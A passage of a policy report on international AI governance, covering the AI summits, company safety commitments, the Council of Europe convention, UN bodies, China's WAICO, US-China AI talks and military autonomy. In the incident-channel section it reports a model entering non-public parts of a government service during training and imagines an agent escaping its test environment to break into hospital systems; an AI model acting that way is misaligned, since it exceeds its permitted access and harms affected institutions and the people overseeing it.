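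### Four summits

Britain began a separate series of AI summits in 2023. The table shows which governments accepted the main declaration at each one. None of the declarations is legally binding.

| Summit | Who signed | Who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | Russia, which Britain did not invite |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU at leaders' level; 27 countries and the EU at ministers' level | China, which took part in the ministers' session |
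| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and international organizations, including the United States, Britain and China | No leading AI power |

The Bletchley declaration was vague, but the summit led to practical results. Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and several other countries copied them. The governments at Bletchley also commissioned a regular scientific review. More than 100 experts contributed to its second full edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), and 29 countries, including China but not the United States, nominated advisers. The advisers commented on technical matters without committing their governments to any policy.

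The ministers came closest to setting a red line at Seoul, where they said they would develop proposals on the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks become severe. The proposals were to be ready for the Paris summit nine months later. Governments could have based a red line on such thresholds, but the Paris statement did not include any thresholds.

France chose "action" as the theme of its summit and shifted the emphasis from catastrophic risks to investment, jobs and energy use. US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Britain refused to sign the declaration for nearly the opposite reason, complaining that it said too little about national security and was not practical enough about global governance. Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the summit a missed opportunity.

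The United States signed again in New Delhi, where the terms were easier to accept. India wanted to spread the benefits of AI to poorer countries, and the declaration relies on voluntary projects to do so. Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, said there that "we totally reject global governance of AI." His government could still sign because the declaration imposed no rules. Between the Bletchley and New Delhi summits, the number of signatories roughly tripled, while the subject moved away from the dangers that had prompted the first summit.

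### Did the companies keep their Seoul promises?

The most specific promises of the summit series came from companies. At Seoul, 16 developers, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable and explaining how the company would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

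Governments appointed nobody to check whether the companies had published their frameworks, so outside groups did. The evaluation group METR found that 12 of the 20 companies had published one by 2025. The other eight were mostly smaller or less advanced developers, but they included Zhipu and France's Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI published only a draft by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months but took about six.

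In late 2025, SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored the 12 frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every point would have scored only 52%. Nearly all the companies failed to state in numbers how much risk they would tolerate, or to name the capabilities that would make them pause development.

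SaferAI's criteria are stricter than the Seoul text, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The missing thresholds are a more direct failure, because setting them was the core of the promise.

Individual models have also caused disputes. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public weeks before it published a safety report. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of violating the Seoul commitments, and Google said it was keeping them. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause seems hard to reconcile with the promise not to develop a model whose risks it could not contain. No one had the authority to rule on either case.

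The commitments still led several companies to write their first safety frameworks, and the EU and California later made such frameworks a legal duty for the largest developers. Lawmakers might have found it harder to require these frameworks if none had existed. This is probably the best civilian example of a voluntary promise becoming an obligation, although it took domestic and European law to make it binding.

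### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 countries, separate from the European Union. In September 2024 it opened for signature the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2026) describes as the first legally binding international treaty of its kind. Countries that join must make sure the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also give people a way to complain about decisions that seriously affect them, and consider whether some uses call for a ban or a moratorium.

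Twenty-one parties had signed the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* by late October 2026, according to the Dutch government's treaty database on Overheid.nl. Only the European Union had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay had signed from outside the Council of Europe, but China and Russia had not signed.

The treaty needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe members, as Wahl explains in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU is not a member, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. No EU country has signed separately. The three must therefore come from countries such as Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. None of them has ratified the treaty in the two years since it opened for signature.

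Even in force, the convention would cover very little frontier AI. It excludes national defence, and governments may exempt activities that protect their national security, as long as those activities comply with international law. It also exempts research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights or democracy. That exemption would usually cover a company's training run, so the treaty would apply only once the model was ready for users.

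The treaty is also weak on private companies, because each government can choose between applying the treaty's principles to them directly and taking "other appropriate measures". The EU and Norway have declared that they will apply the principles, while Ukraine has chosen other measures. The EU says it will do this mainly through its existing AI Act, so ratification adds few new duties for companies in Europe. The treaty could matter more in countries with no such law, if they ratify it.

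The treaty still has some value despite these gaps. It is meant to protect people when government agencies use AI to decide on benefits, policing or asylum, and a citizen could use it to demand an explanation. But it was never meant to restrain a race between powerful states, and its exemptions for defence and security exclude the parts of government where that race is most intense.

### Resolutions at the United Nations

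Most countries had no part in the OECD, G7 or Council of Europe texts. A UN advisory body reported in 2024 that only seven countries belonged to all seven of the leading AI initiatives outside the UN, while 118 belonged to none. The UN's main advantage is that nearly every country is already a member. Each of its 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on matters like AI are only recommendations, which is the UN's main weakness as a place to agree on AI rules.

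In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI, drafted by the United States. It calls on countries to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law. In July the Assembly adopted a resolution drafted by China on helping poorer countries build their own AI capacity. Both resolutions passed without a vote, and neither country opposed the other's. Neither resolution covers military uses of AI, which the UN handles separately.

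Five civil society coalitions have tried to build on the first resolution. In the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), they cite it as an explicit call for prohibitions or moratoria on AI that poses unacceptable risks to human rights. This slightly overstates the resolution, which names no specific systems and lets each government judge which ones to stop using.

World leaders went further that September in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology. They promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue among governments. Almost a year later, on 26 August 2025, the Assembly agreed on how the two would work and adopted resolution 79/325, again by consensus. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* summarizes the debate, in which supporters wanted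 different things. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, wanted help with building capacity and a real voice in decisions. The EU cared more about the panel's scientific independence and about including people from outside government.

### The Scientific Panel and its first report

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. The UN chose them from more than 2,600 candidates. The General Assembly would normally have approved the list without a vote, but in February 2026 the United States demanded one. Its delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She added that the UN should not try to "regulate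 or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because the Russian nominee had close links to a state-owned bank. The Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, along with Russia and China. The American objection is somewhat odd, because the Panel can only assess evidence, not regulate, and six months earlier the same administration had let the resolution creating it pass without a vote. But Washington may fear, realistically, that a respected UN assessment would give other governments a reason to regulate American companies.

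The Panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner. The *Preliminary Report* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026) lists scientists from both Iran and Israel among the members. Two Americans also serve, despite their government's vote.

The Panel published that first report on 1 July 2026. It covers seven areas, from the state of the science to the risks. The Panel concluded that nobody can currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, according to eWeek's *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause ‘Catastrophic Harm’*. Bengio said that AI's capabilities "are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt". The Panel also doubts whether existing liability law can hold multinational companies responsible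 for the harm their AI products cause, and it warns that AI can erode people's shared sense of reality.

Much of this will be familiar to readers of the reports that followed Bletchley. The UN version probably adds standing more than new findings, since governments that had no part in the Bletchley process helped to approve its authors. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Urvashi Aneja and Aarushi Gupta (2026) of Digital Futures Lab, an Indian research group, object that the report acknowledges corporate power and government misuse but seldom identifies who is responsible. Their criticism is fair, though a panel that depends on the goodwill of 193 governments would find it hard to name those responsible.

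### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. It drew more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, including six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the event. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an article by legal scholars in EJIL: Talk!, gives higher figures of more than 4,200 people and nearly 170 countries. The summit where the Holy See presented Leo's encyclical opened in the same building on the second day.

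UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Dialogue's opening session that AI amounted to an experiment on whole societies "without a plan, and without consent", according to UN Ukraine's *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust* (2026). Aneja and Gupta describe the United States, which has the most advanced laboratories, as outside the Dialogue or on its edges, and consider its absence an important political signal.

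The delegates did not negotiate anything, and the organizers had not intended them to. The United Nations says plainly that the Dialogue "is not a negotiating forum". The only formal result was a summary by the two co-chairs, 18 pages long, which they published on 8 September. They identify four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI holds great promise, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks.
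- Large gaps in computing power, data and skills determine which countries can benefit, so investment and cooperation are essential.
- Everyone should consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

These points are the co-chairs' own observations. They bind nobody, and governments did not approve the wording. The second point calls for sustained investment but names no donor or sum. The third is a request to consider human rights, which is weaker than a request to comply with human rights law. None of the four mentions a limit on frontier models, an inspection or a deadline. The fullest extract, in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, refers to the need to "identify areas of possible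 convergence", so governments have yet to work out some of the areas where they might agree.

The co-chairs acknowledged that governments still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", in a passage that the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes.

The national statements show deep disagreement. Scholars writing for EJIL: Talk! looked for a common starting point and found that human rights did not provide one. The EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, Türkiye and Japan did not mention human rights. The split is not simply between democracies and autocracies, since Japan is a democracy. Uruguay also differed from the Group of 77, although it had spoken on the group's behalf in February. The scholars found very little in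 the statements about where governments could address threats to peace and security.

One theme, access to AI for every country, might produce real commitments. *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), from the South Centre, a policy organization that developing countries run together, shows what many developing countries mean by access. The South Centre asked governments to keep their existing promises, with financing and measurable progress. Guterres announced a network for building capacity and pressed for a global fund, which does not yet exist.

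Wanting access to AI is reasonable, but wider access does not by itself slow the most dangerous projects, as international limits are meant to do. Aneja and Gupta go further and criticize the UN for assuming that more access to AI is always good. A bargain could still combine access with limits, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did when it offered civilian nuclear technology to countries that gave up the bomb, but nobody in Geneva had the authority to propose one.

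The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. They must also hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for governing AI, in time for a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027. This round should be harder than the one in Geneva because governments will have to accept or reject actual wording, which they avoided there.

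### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

Nine days after the Dialogue ended, China founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang had proposed in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will have its headquarters, according to the *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Guterres attended the ceremony.

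The founding members include Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia, Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Belarus, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela. Digital Policy Alert's *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) includes China among the 29. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) reports that eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. That brought the total to at least 37.

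None of the members named in these accounts belongs to the G7. Some critics will see the organization as a Chinese bloc, and the presence of Russia, Belarus and Iran supports that view. But Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa are hardly Chinese clients, and Georgia has also signed the Council of Europe convention. Many governments seem willing to join any initiative open to them, especially if it might bring them technology or training.

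Governments have signed an agreement founding WAICO, but it is much less clear what the organization will do. China says WAICO will promote cooperation and the "healthy, orderly development" of AI, and describes it as independent and faithful to the UN Charter. A body with these aims could train officials and share software, or it could write safety rules. Chinese officials have announced no limits that members, including China, would have to observe. Until they do, WAICO is stronger evidence that China wants to host international cooperation than that it is willing to accept constraints.

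### Should talk come before obligations?

Aneja and Gupta think another forum for describing AI's harms would add little, because researchers and campaigners had documented most of those on the Geneva agenda years earlier. They want the Dialogue to separate the questions that still need debate from the harms that people already understand, and to demand mandatory disclosure and enforceable red lines for those harms. The coalitions in the Global Network Initiative's report already have a list of red lines, which includes biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and AI that meaningfully helps people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

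The evidence from Seoul supports their impatience. Governments promised proposals on thresholds and did not deliver them, and most companies published frameworks that lacked usable thresholds. Neither group faced a penalty. Research on treaty enforcement also supports their impatience.

Defenders of the UN process reply that an agreement has to exist before anyone can enforce it, and that governments with such different views will not sign one until they agree on some facts and know each other's officials. The UN says it deliberately chose a format without negotiation so that every country could take part on an equal footing. A small delegation can speak freely if its words will not end up in a legal text. *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, argues that including everyone makes the forum legitimate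 but also makes it harder to agree on more than the minimum every country will accept.

Earlier environmental agreements offer some support for starting with talk. In 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which set no limits and mostly asked members to share research. But it gave negotiators a framework, and two years later they added the Montreal Protocol, which did set limits.

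Climate change is the less encouraging precedent. Governments set up a scientific panel in 1988 and a framework treaty in 1992. The panel's work has been excellent, and governments approve its summaries line by line, but annual carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half since 1990. Fossil fuels have been far harder to give up than ozone-destroying gases, and frontier AI looks more like fossil fuels because of its economic value.

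Talks have produced practical cooperation on a smaller scale. After the Seoul summit, ten governments, including the United States and the EU, formed a network of AI safety institutes. Staff from the institutes have tested models together and compared their methods, and a future inspection system would need people with that kind of experience. However, China does not belong to the network, so its members are gaining this experience mostly with friendly governments.

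The defenders' argument also depends on having enough time. The co-chairs needed two months to summarize a two-day meeting, and the Dialogue will not meet again until May 2027. OpenAI has halted training twice since the delegates arrived in Geneva. A process that builds trust over a decade may be right for questions such as access and liability, which will still matter then, but it is much less suitable for deciding how to restrain the next generation of models.

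More basically, shared facts help only if the governments that would have to accept limits also accept the source of the facts. The United States voted against the UN Panel, nominated no adviser to the 2026 safety report and largely stayed away from Geneva. China takes part in all three but has not offered in any of them to restrain its own laboratories. More meetings of the other 160 countries cannot compensate for that, although they could make staying out diplomatically harder.

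## What have the United States and China agreed with each other?

The United States and China agree that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They have also promised to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. None of this is a treaty or limits what either country may build. The talks behind these promises began in 2024, stopped for about two years and resumed in 2026.

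### From Geneva to Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023, according to a chronology by Fudan University. Their envoys met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* (Keaten, 2024) described the plan as an opening exchange of views on AI's risks and possible shared standards. In the end, American officials complained about China's misuse of AI, Chinese officials complained about US restrictions on their industry, and the two sides issued no joint statement.

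MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the meeting stalled partly because of who attended. They want both countries to send senior officials together with genuine technical experts. Later in 2024, the two governments agreed to arrange another round (Geopolitechs, *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*), but it never took place under Biden.

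The talks still led to one result. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement was not legally binding and included no way to check compliance. It probably didn't change anyone's plans either, since neither government seems to have wanted a machine to make that decision. But China had suspended arms control talks with Washington four months earlier over American arms sales to Taiwan, so any joint statement on nuclear weapons was an achievement. Both governments also published it, so it is a useful standard for judging later claims about what they have agreed.

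### The 2026 talks

Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days later, a Chinese spokesman announced that the two leaders had agreed to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the planned talks one of the visit's three most important achievements. Specialists were more cautious in *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum published by Stanford University's DigiChina project, where they considered the promise of the new channels uncertain.

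The talks took four months to arrange. In July, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (Washington Examiner, 2026) relayed a Reuters report that they would be the first on AI under Trump. On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York. They mainly discussed trade but also covered AI, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (Zhang, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

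Xi arrived in Washington three days later, and few people expected much on AI. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks. Trump ruled out new guardrails, saying of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is," and that China felt the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). On the same day, Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that officials were discussing them anyway. Xi told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and jointly prevent the misuse of AI, according to the Chinese account cited by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*.

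### One agreement with two names

The White House published the US list of results late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the Chinese list the next day in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). AI is the seventh of the eight items on the Chinese list.

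| | White House | Chinese Foreign Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Stage reached | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

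The two governments' wording is so close that officials probably worked from a common draft. Both also wrote of the "next" exchange, so they seem to count the New York meeting as the first.

The most obvious difference between the two governments is what they call the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence", and the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead. China's Foreign Ministry replied that it "respects the U.S. formulation" (ChinaTechNews, *Beijing Respects U.S. Move to Rebrand Artificial Intelligence as 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), but it kept writing "AI" in its own texts.

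This could matter in a rule about which incidents to report, though it hardly matters in a press release, because the Trump administration uses the new term for AI in general. AI researchers normally reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human experts, so a government that wanted to hide an embarrassing accident could argue that the model involved was not intelligent enough for the rule to apply. The two countries could avoid this problem by adopting an existing definition, as the European Union and the Council of Europe did with the OECD's.

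Both texts also omit more important details. Neither government has announced which incidents count, who will staff the channel, or what either side must do after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Bessent has promised only that each government will be able to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving its models.

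### How one alert might go

Suppose an AI agent that an American company is training escapes from its test environment and breaks into the computers of a hospital group in Chengdu. Something similar has already happened to an American ally. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. According to EconoTimes, the company found no evidence that individual records were involved.

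The hospital's staff in Chengdu can see only an intrusion from American servers. According to a text from Tsinghua University, such an incident between rivals who distrust each other "could easily be misinterpreted as intentional escalation". An alert might prevent that misreading, but only if people in both countries had already settled several matters.

The company would have to tell the US government quickly. California law gives frontier developers 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A national duty to report within an hour or two would suit the channel much better.

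American officials would then have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. Bessent's proposal in New York covered threats to national security, and a hospital break-in might not look like such a threat in Washington but could easily look like one in Beijing. A low threshold would produce a stream of minor alerts, each of which might reveal a weakness in an American company's security. If the threshold were high, officials would have to guess how the event looked to Beijing, and that uncertainty is why they would need the channel.

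The line would also help only if somebody in Beijing answered it. The two defence ministries have had a telephone link since 2008, but China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. Bessent and He, who discussed the idea of a line, are both economic officials, but cyber agencies or the armed forces would probably hear of an intrusion first.

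The hospital could shut the agent out faster if the message included the addresses the agent was using and how it got in. But those details might also expose a flaw in widely used software that American intelligence agencies were exploiting themselves. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests, in comments reported by EconoTimes, that cooperation could start with non-sensitive technical information. That seems sensible for comparing safety tests, but an alert without sensitive details might not help the hospital much.

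Chinese officials would next have to decide whether to believe the alert, since an attacker could send a false apology as cover. Suppose they at first think the intrusion is equally likely to be deliberate or accidental, and they expect Washington to send an alert after 90% of accidents but only 30% of deliberate attacks. An alert then lowers the probability of a deliberate attack from 50% to 25%, since 0.3/(0.3 + 0.9) = 0.25. If no alert comes, the probability rises to about 88%, since 0.7/(0.7 + 0.1) = 0.875.

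So a channel can make things worse if nobody uses it in time. Silence from Washington would mean very little if there were no channel, but once there was one, officials in Beijing would take silence as a sign of guilt, even if the company had simply not yet told its own government.

Finally, the two governments would have to know what they owed each other afterwards. The Americans might have to make the company stop the training run, keep its records and report when the danger was over. The Chinese might have to hold off on retaliating for a set number of hours. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries lack both shared criteria for sending an alert and a common understanding of how to respond.

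### The hotline of 1963

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The real hotline between Washington and Moscow was a pair of teleprinters, which negotiators chose because written messages are harder to misunderstand than speech. Before it was set up, during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from Nikita Khrushchev.

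The United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum on their hotline on 20 June 1963, and the line was working by the end of August. It specified the cable route, a backup radio link and the equipment at each end, and committed each government to delivering messages promptly to its leader. By comparison, the 2026 channel between the United States and China so far consists of one sentence in each government's list of results.

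The hotline's designers also had an easier job. They did not have to define a crisis, because governments owned all the weapons that mattered and leaders could decide for themselves when to write. But an AI incident will usually begin inside a private company, so somebody has to decide in advance what the company must report.

The hotline was useful for explaining ambiguous events. In June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American intelligence ship *Liberty*. The US Navy sent aircraft toward it, and President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were only going to investigate. Without that message, Soviet commanders could have thought the United States was joining the war.

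A September 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a closer model for AI because it specified both when to raise an alert and what to do afterwards. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of nuclear war. The country whose weapon was involved also had to try to make it harmless. But the agreement came eight years after the hotline, and AI diplomats may not have that long to reach a similar one.

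### What did Trump and Xi agree in Shenzhen?

Bessent gave the fullest preview of the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He expected the two countries to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned that their interests would not always coincide. China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention model testing or human authority.

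Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He first described the agreement as covering "any military decisions that SI makes", but then spoke of "major military actions", and later said that neither country should launch a major military operation without a human being involved.

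A rule covering every military decision would require a person to take part each time a ship's defences fired at an incoming missile. A rule covering only major operations would leave such systems alone and forbid machines that start wars by themselves, which no government is likely to want. Bessent did not explain what "involved" means either. It could mean that an officer makes the decision, or only that an officer can cancel it.

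The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military decisions. According to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump called for cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

Xi's words are broad enough to cover weapons, so the two accounts do not contradict each other. But both governments published the same sentence after the Lima meeting, whereas the only evidence for Shenzhen is one American official's description of a conversation. It would be safer to treat the Shenzhen agreement as an informal understanding until China confirms it or somebody writes it down. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that by 28 November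 neither government had explained how it would work.

Trump also used the summit to oppose global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). This is consistent with his dealings with Xi, because his administration accepts bilateral talks but rejects international authority. In a post Stan quotes, Michael Kratsios wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward" global governance of AI, which he had earlier rejected in New Delhi. Xi, however, had called for shared governance rules and technical standards at a conference in Shanghai in July.

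### Did the November round take place?

There is no public sign that officials held a separate round of the dialogue in November. EconoTimes reported that the governments still had not announced a date for one two days before the Shenzhen meeting. No account of a session had appeared by early December.

Officials may have met quietly, or they may count the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen as the promised exchange, since Bessent had said it would advance the dialogue. A delay of a few weeks would be normal in diplomacy. But the November exchange was the only part of the September agreement on AI with a deadline, so it was the only part outsiders could easily check.

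### Symbolism or a beginning?

Sceptics can point to a pattern of promises without details. Before the Washington summit, Stan (2026) noted in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the May meeting had produced no signed agreement on AI. The September meeting produced a dialogue that already existed in principle and a channel without rules. Trump had said in advance that he wanted nothing to change. Three days before he met Xi in Shenzhen, his Commerce Department tightened its controls on AI chips. On this reading, the talks let both leaders look responsible while each tries to win.

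The Washington summit produced no major breakthroughs, but some experts thought regular contact between officials could keep problems from escalating, the Associated Press reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, saw an effort to make the relationship more durable than the two leaders' friendship. The two militaries had also agreed to conclude a separate memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

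The Cold War gives this view some support. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than seven weeks after the hotline memorandum. But they had been negotiating over tests since 1958, so the hotline was at most a minor cause. The hotline made an accidental war less likely, but it gave neither side much reason to stop building weapons. The arms race continued, and the Soviet stockpile grew from about 4,000 warheads in 1963 to about 40,000 in 1986.

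An AI channel should therefore be judged mainly as protection against misunderstandings. It would be worth having even if it never led to limits, because a government that mistakes an accident for an attack could retaliate or abandon any agreement between the two countries. It would do little to stop either country from building a system it cannot control. The sceptics are right that the agreements of 2026 are very weak evidence that Washington or Beijing is willing to restrain its own laboratories.

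Supporters disagree about how ambitious the talks should be. MacCarthy and Schonander want a modest exchange of technical practices on shared dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons-related misuse and unreliable systems. They would exclude export controls, open-source policy and access to American models from the talks. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening chip controls in return for a safety pact, according to Domino Theory. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, warns in the same article that publicly attributing China's progress to loopholes and illicit copying will make technical talks harder.

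The modest approach could start at once, since neither side would have to give up anything valuable. But a dialogue that excludes chips and access to models excludes most of what each side could offer in exchange for a real limit. Officials could take the two approaches in sequence, first agreeing on who answers an alert and then bargaining over chips.

Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The main unresolved issues are tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce, according to AsiaOne. Stan reports that the United States, which is hosting the summit, has asked the G20 not to govern AI. Any progress on the incident channel is therefore more likely to come from the two leaders' meeting than from the summit's declaration.

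## What has been agreed on AI in weapons and nuclear command?

Diplomats in Geneva have struggled since 2014 with how far a human must be involved in a military decision, the question Bessent left open. They now have a draft that describes autonomous weapons and lists what governments should do to control them, but they have not decided whether any of it will be binding.

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets by itself once someone switches it on. The Geneva draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), uses the term "lethal autonomous weapon system" for anything that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the type of target beforehand, or if it only destroys equipment. A drone that a pilot flies by video does not count, because the pilot selects the target.

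Weapons can fit this description without AI, and some that do are decades old. The Phalanx gun, which US warships have carried since 1980, can detect an incoming missile and fire at it without an order, because a crew would often be too slow. Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar, then dives into it. Both weapons search for a fairly distinctive signal. AI allows weapons to search for targets that are much easier to confuse with civilians, such as trucks and people.

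### Twenty seconds per target

Nearly every government says people should stay in control of weapons that use AI. In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 called this "meaningful human control", and diplomats have argued about the word "meaningful" ever since.

A person who approves every attack can still have little control over who is targeted. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that, according to six intelligence officers, software called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. The officers said the army knew the software was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

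If the officers' account is right, one person could approve 180 targets an hour, and about 18 of them would be mistakes that a 20-second check would probably miss. If a proper examination of the evidence took 15 minutes per target, the same 180 targets would take 45 hours.

To have real control, an officer needs enough information to judge the target, enough time to consider it, and the freedom to refuse. This is hard to turn into a rule because a ship's crew must respond to an incoming missile in well under a minute, while establishing who is in an apartment takes much longer. Negotiators have settled for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves each military to decide what the context requires. The US Defense Department has used a similar phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", since 2012.

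### The Geneva draft

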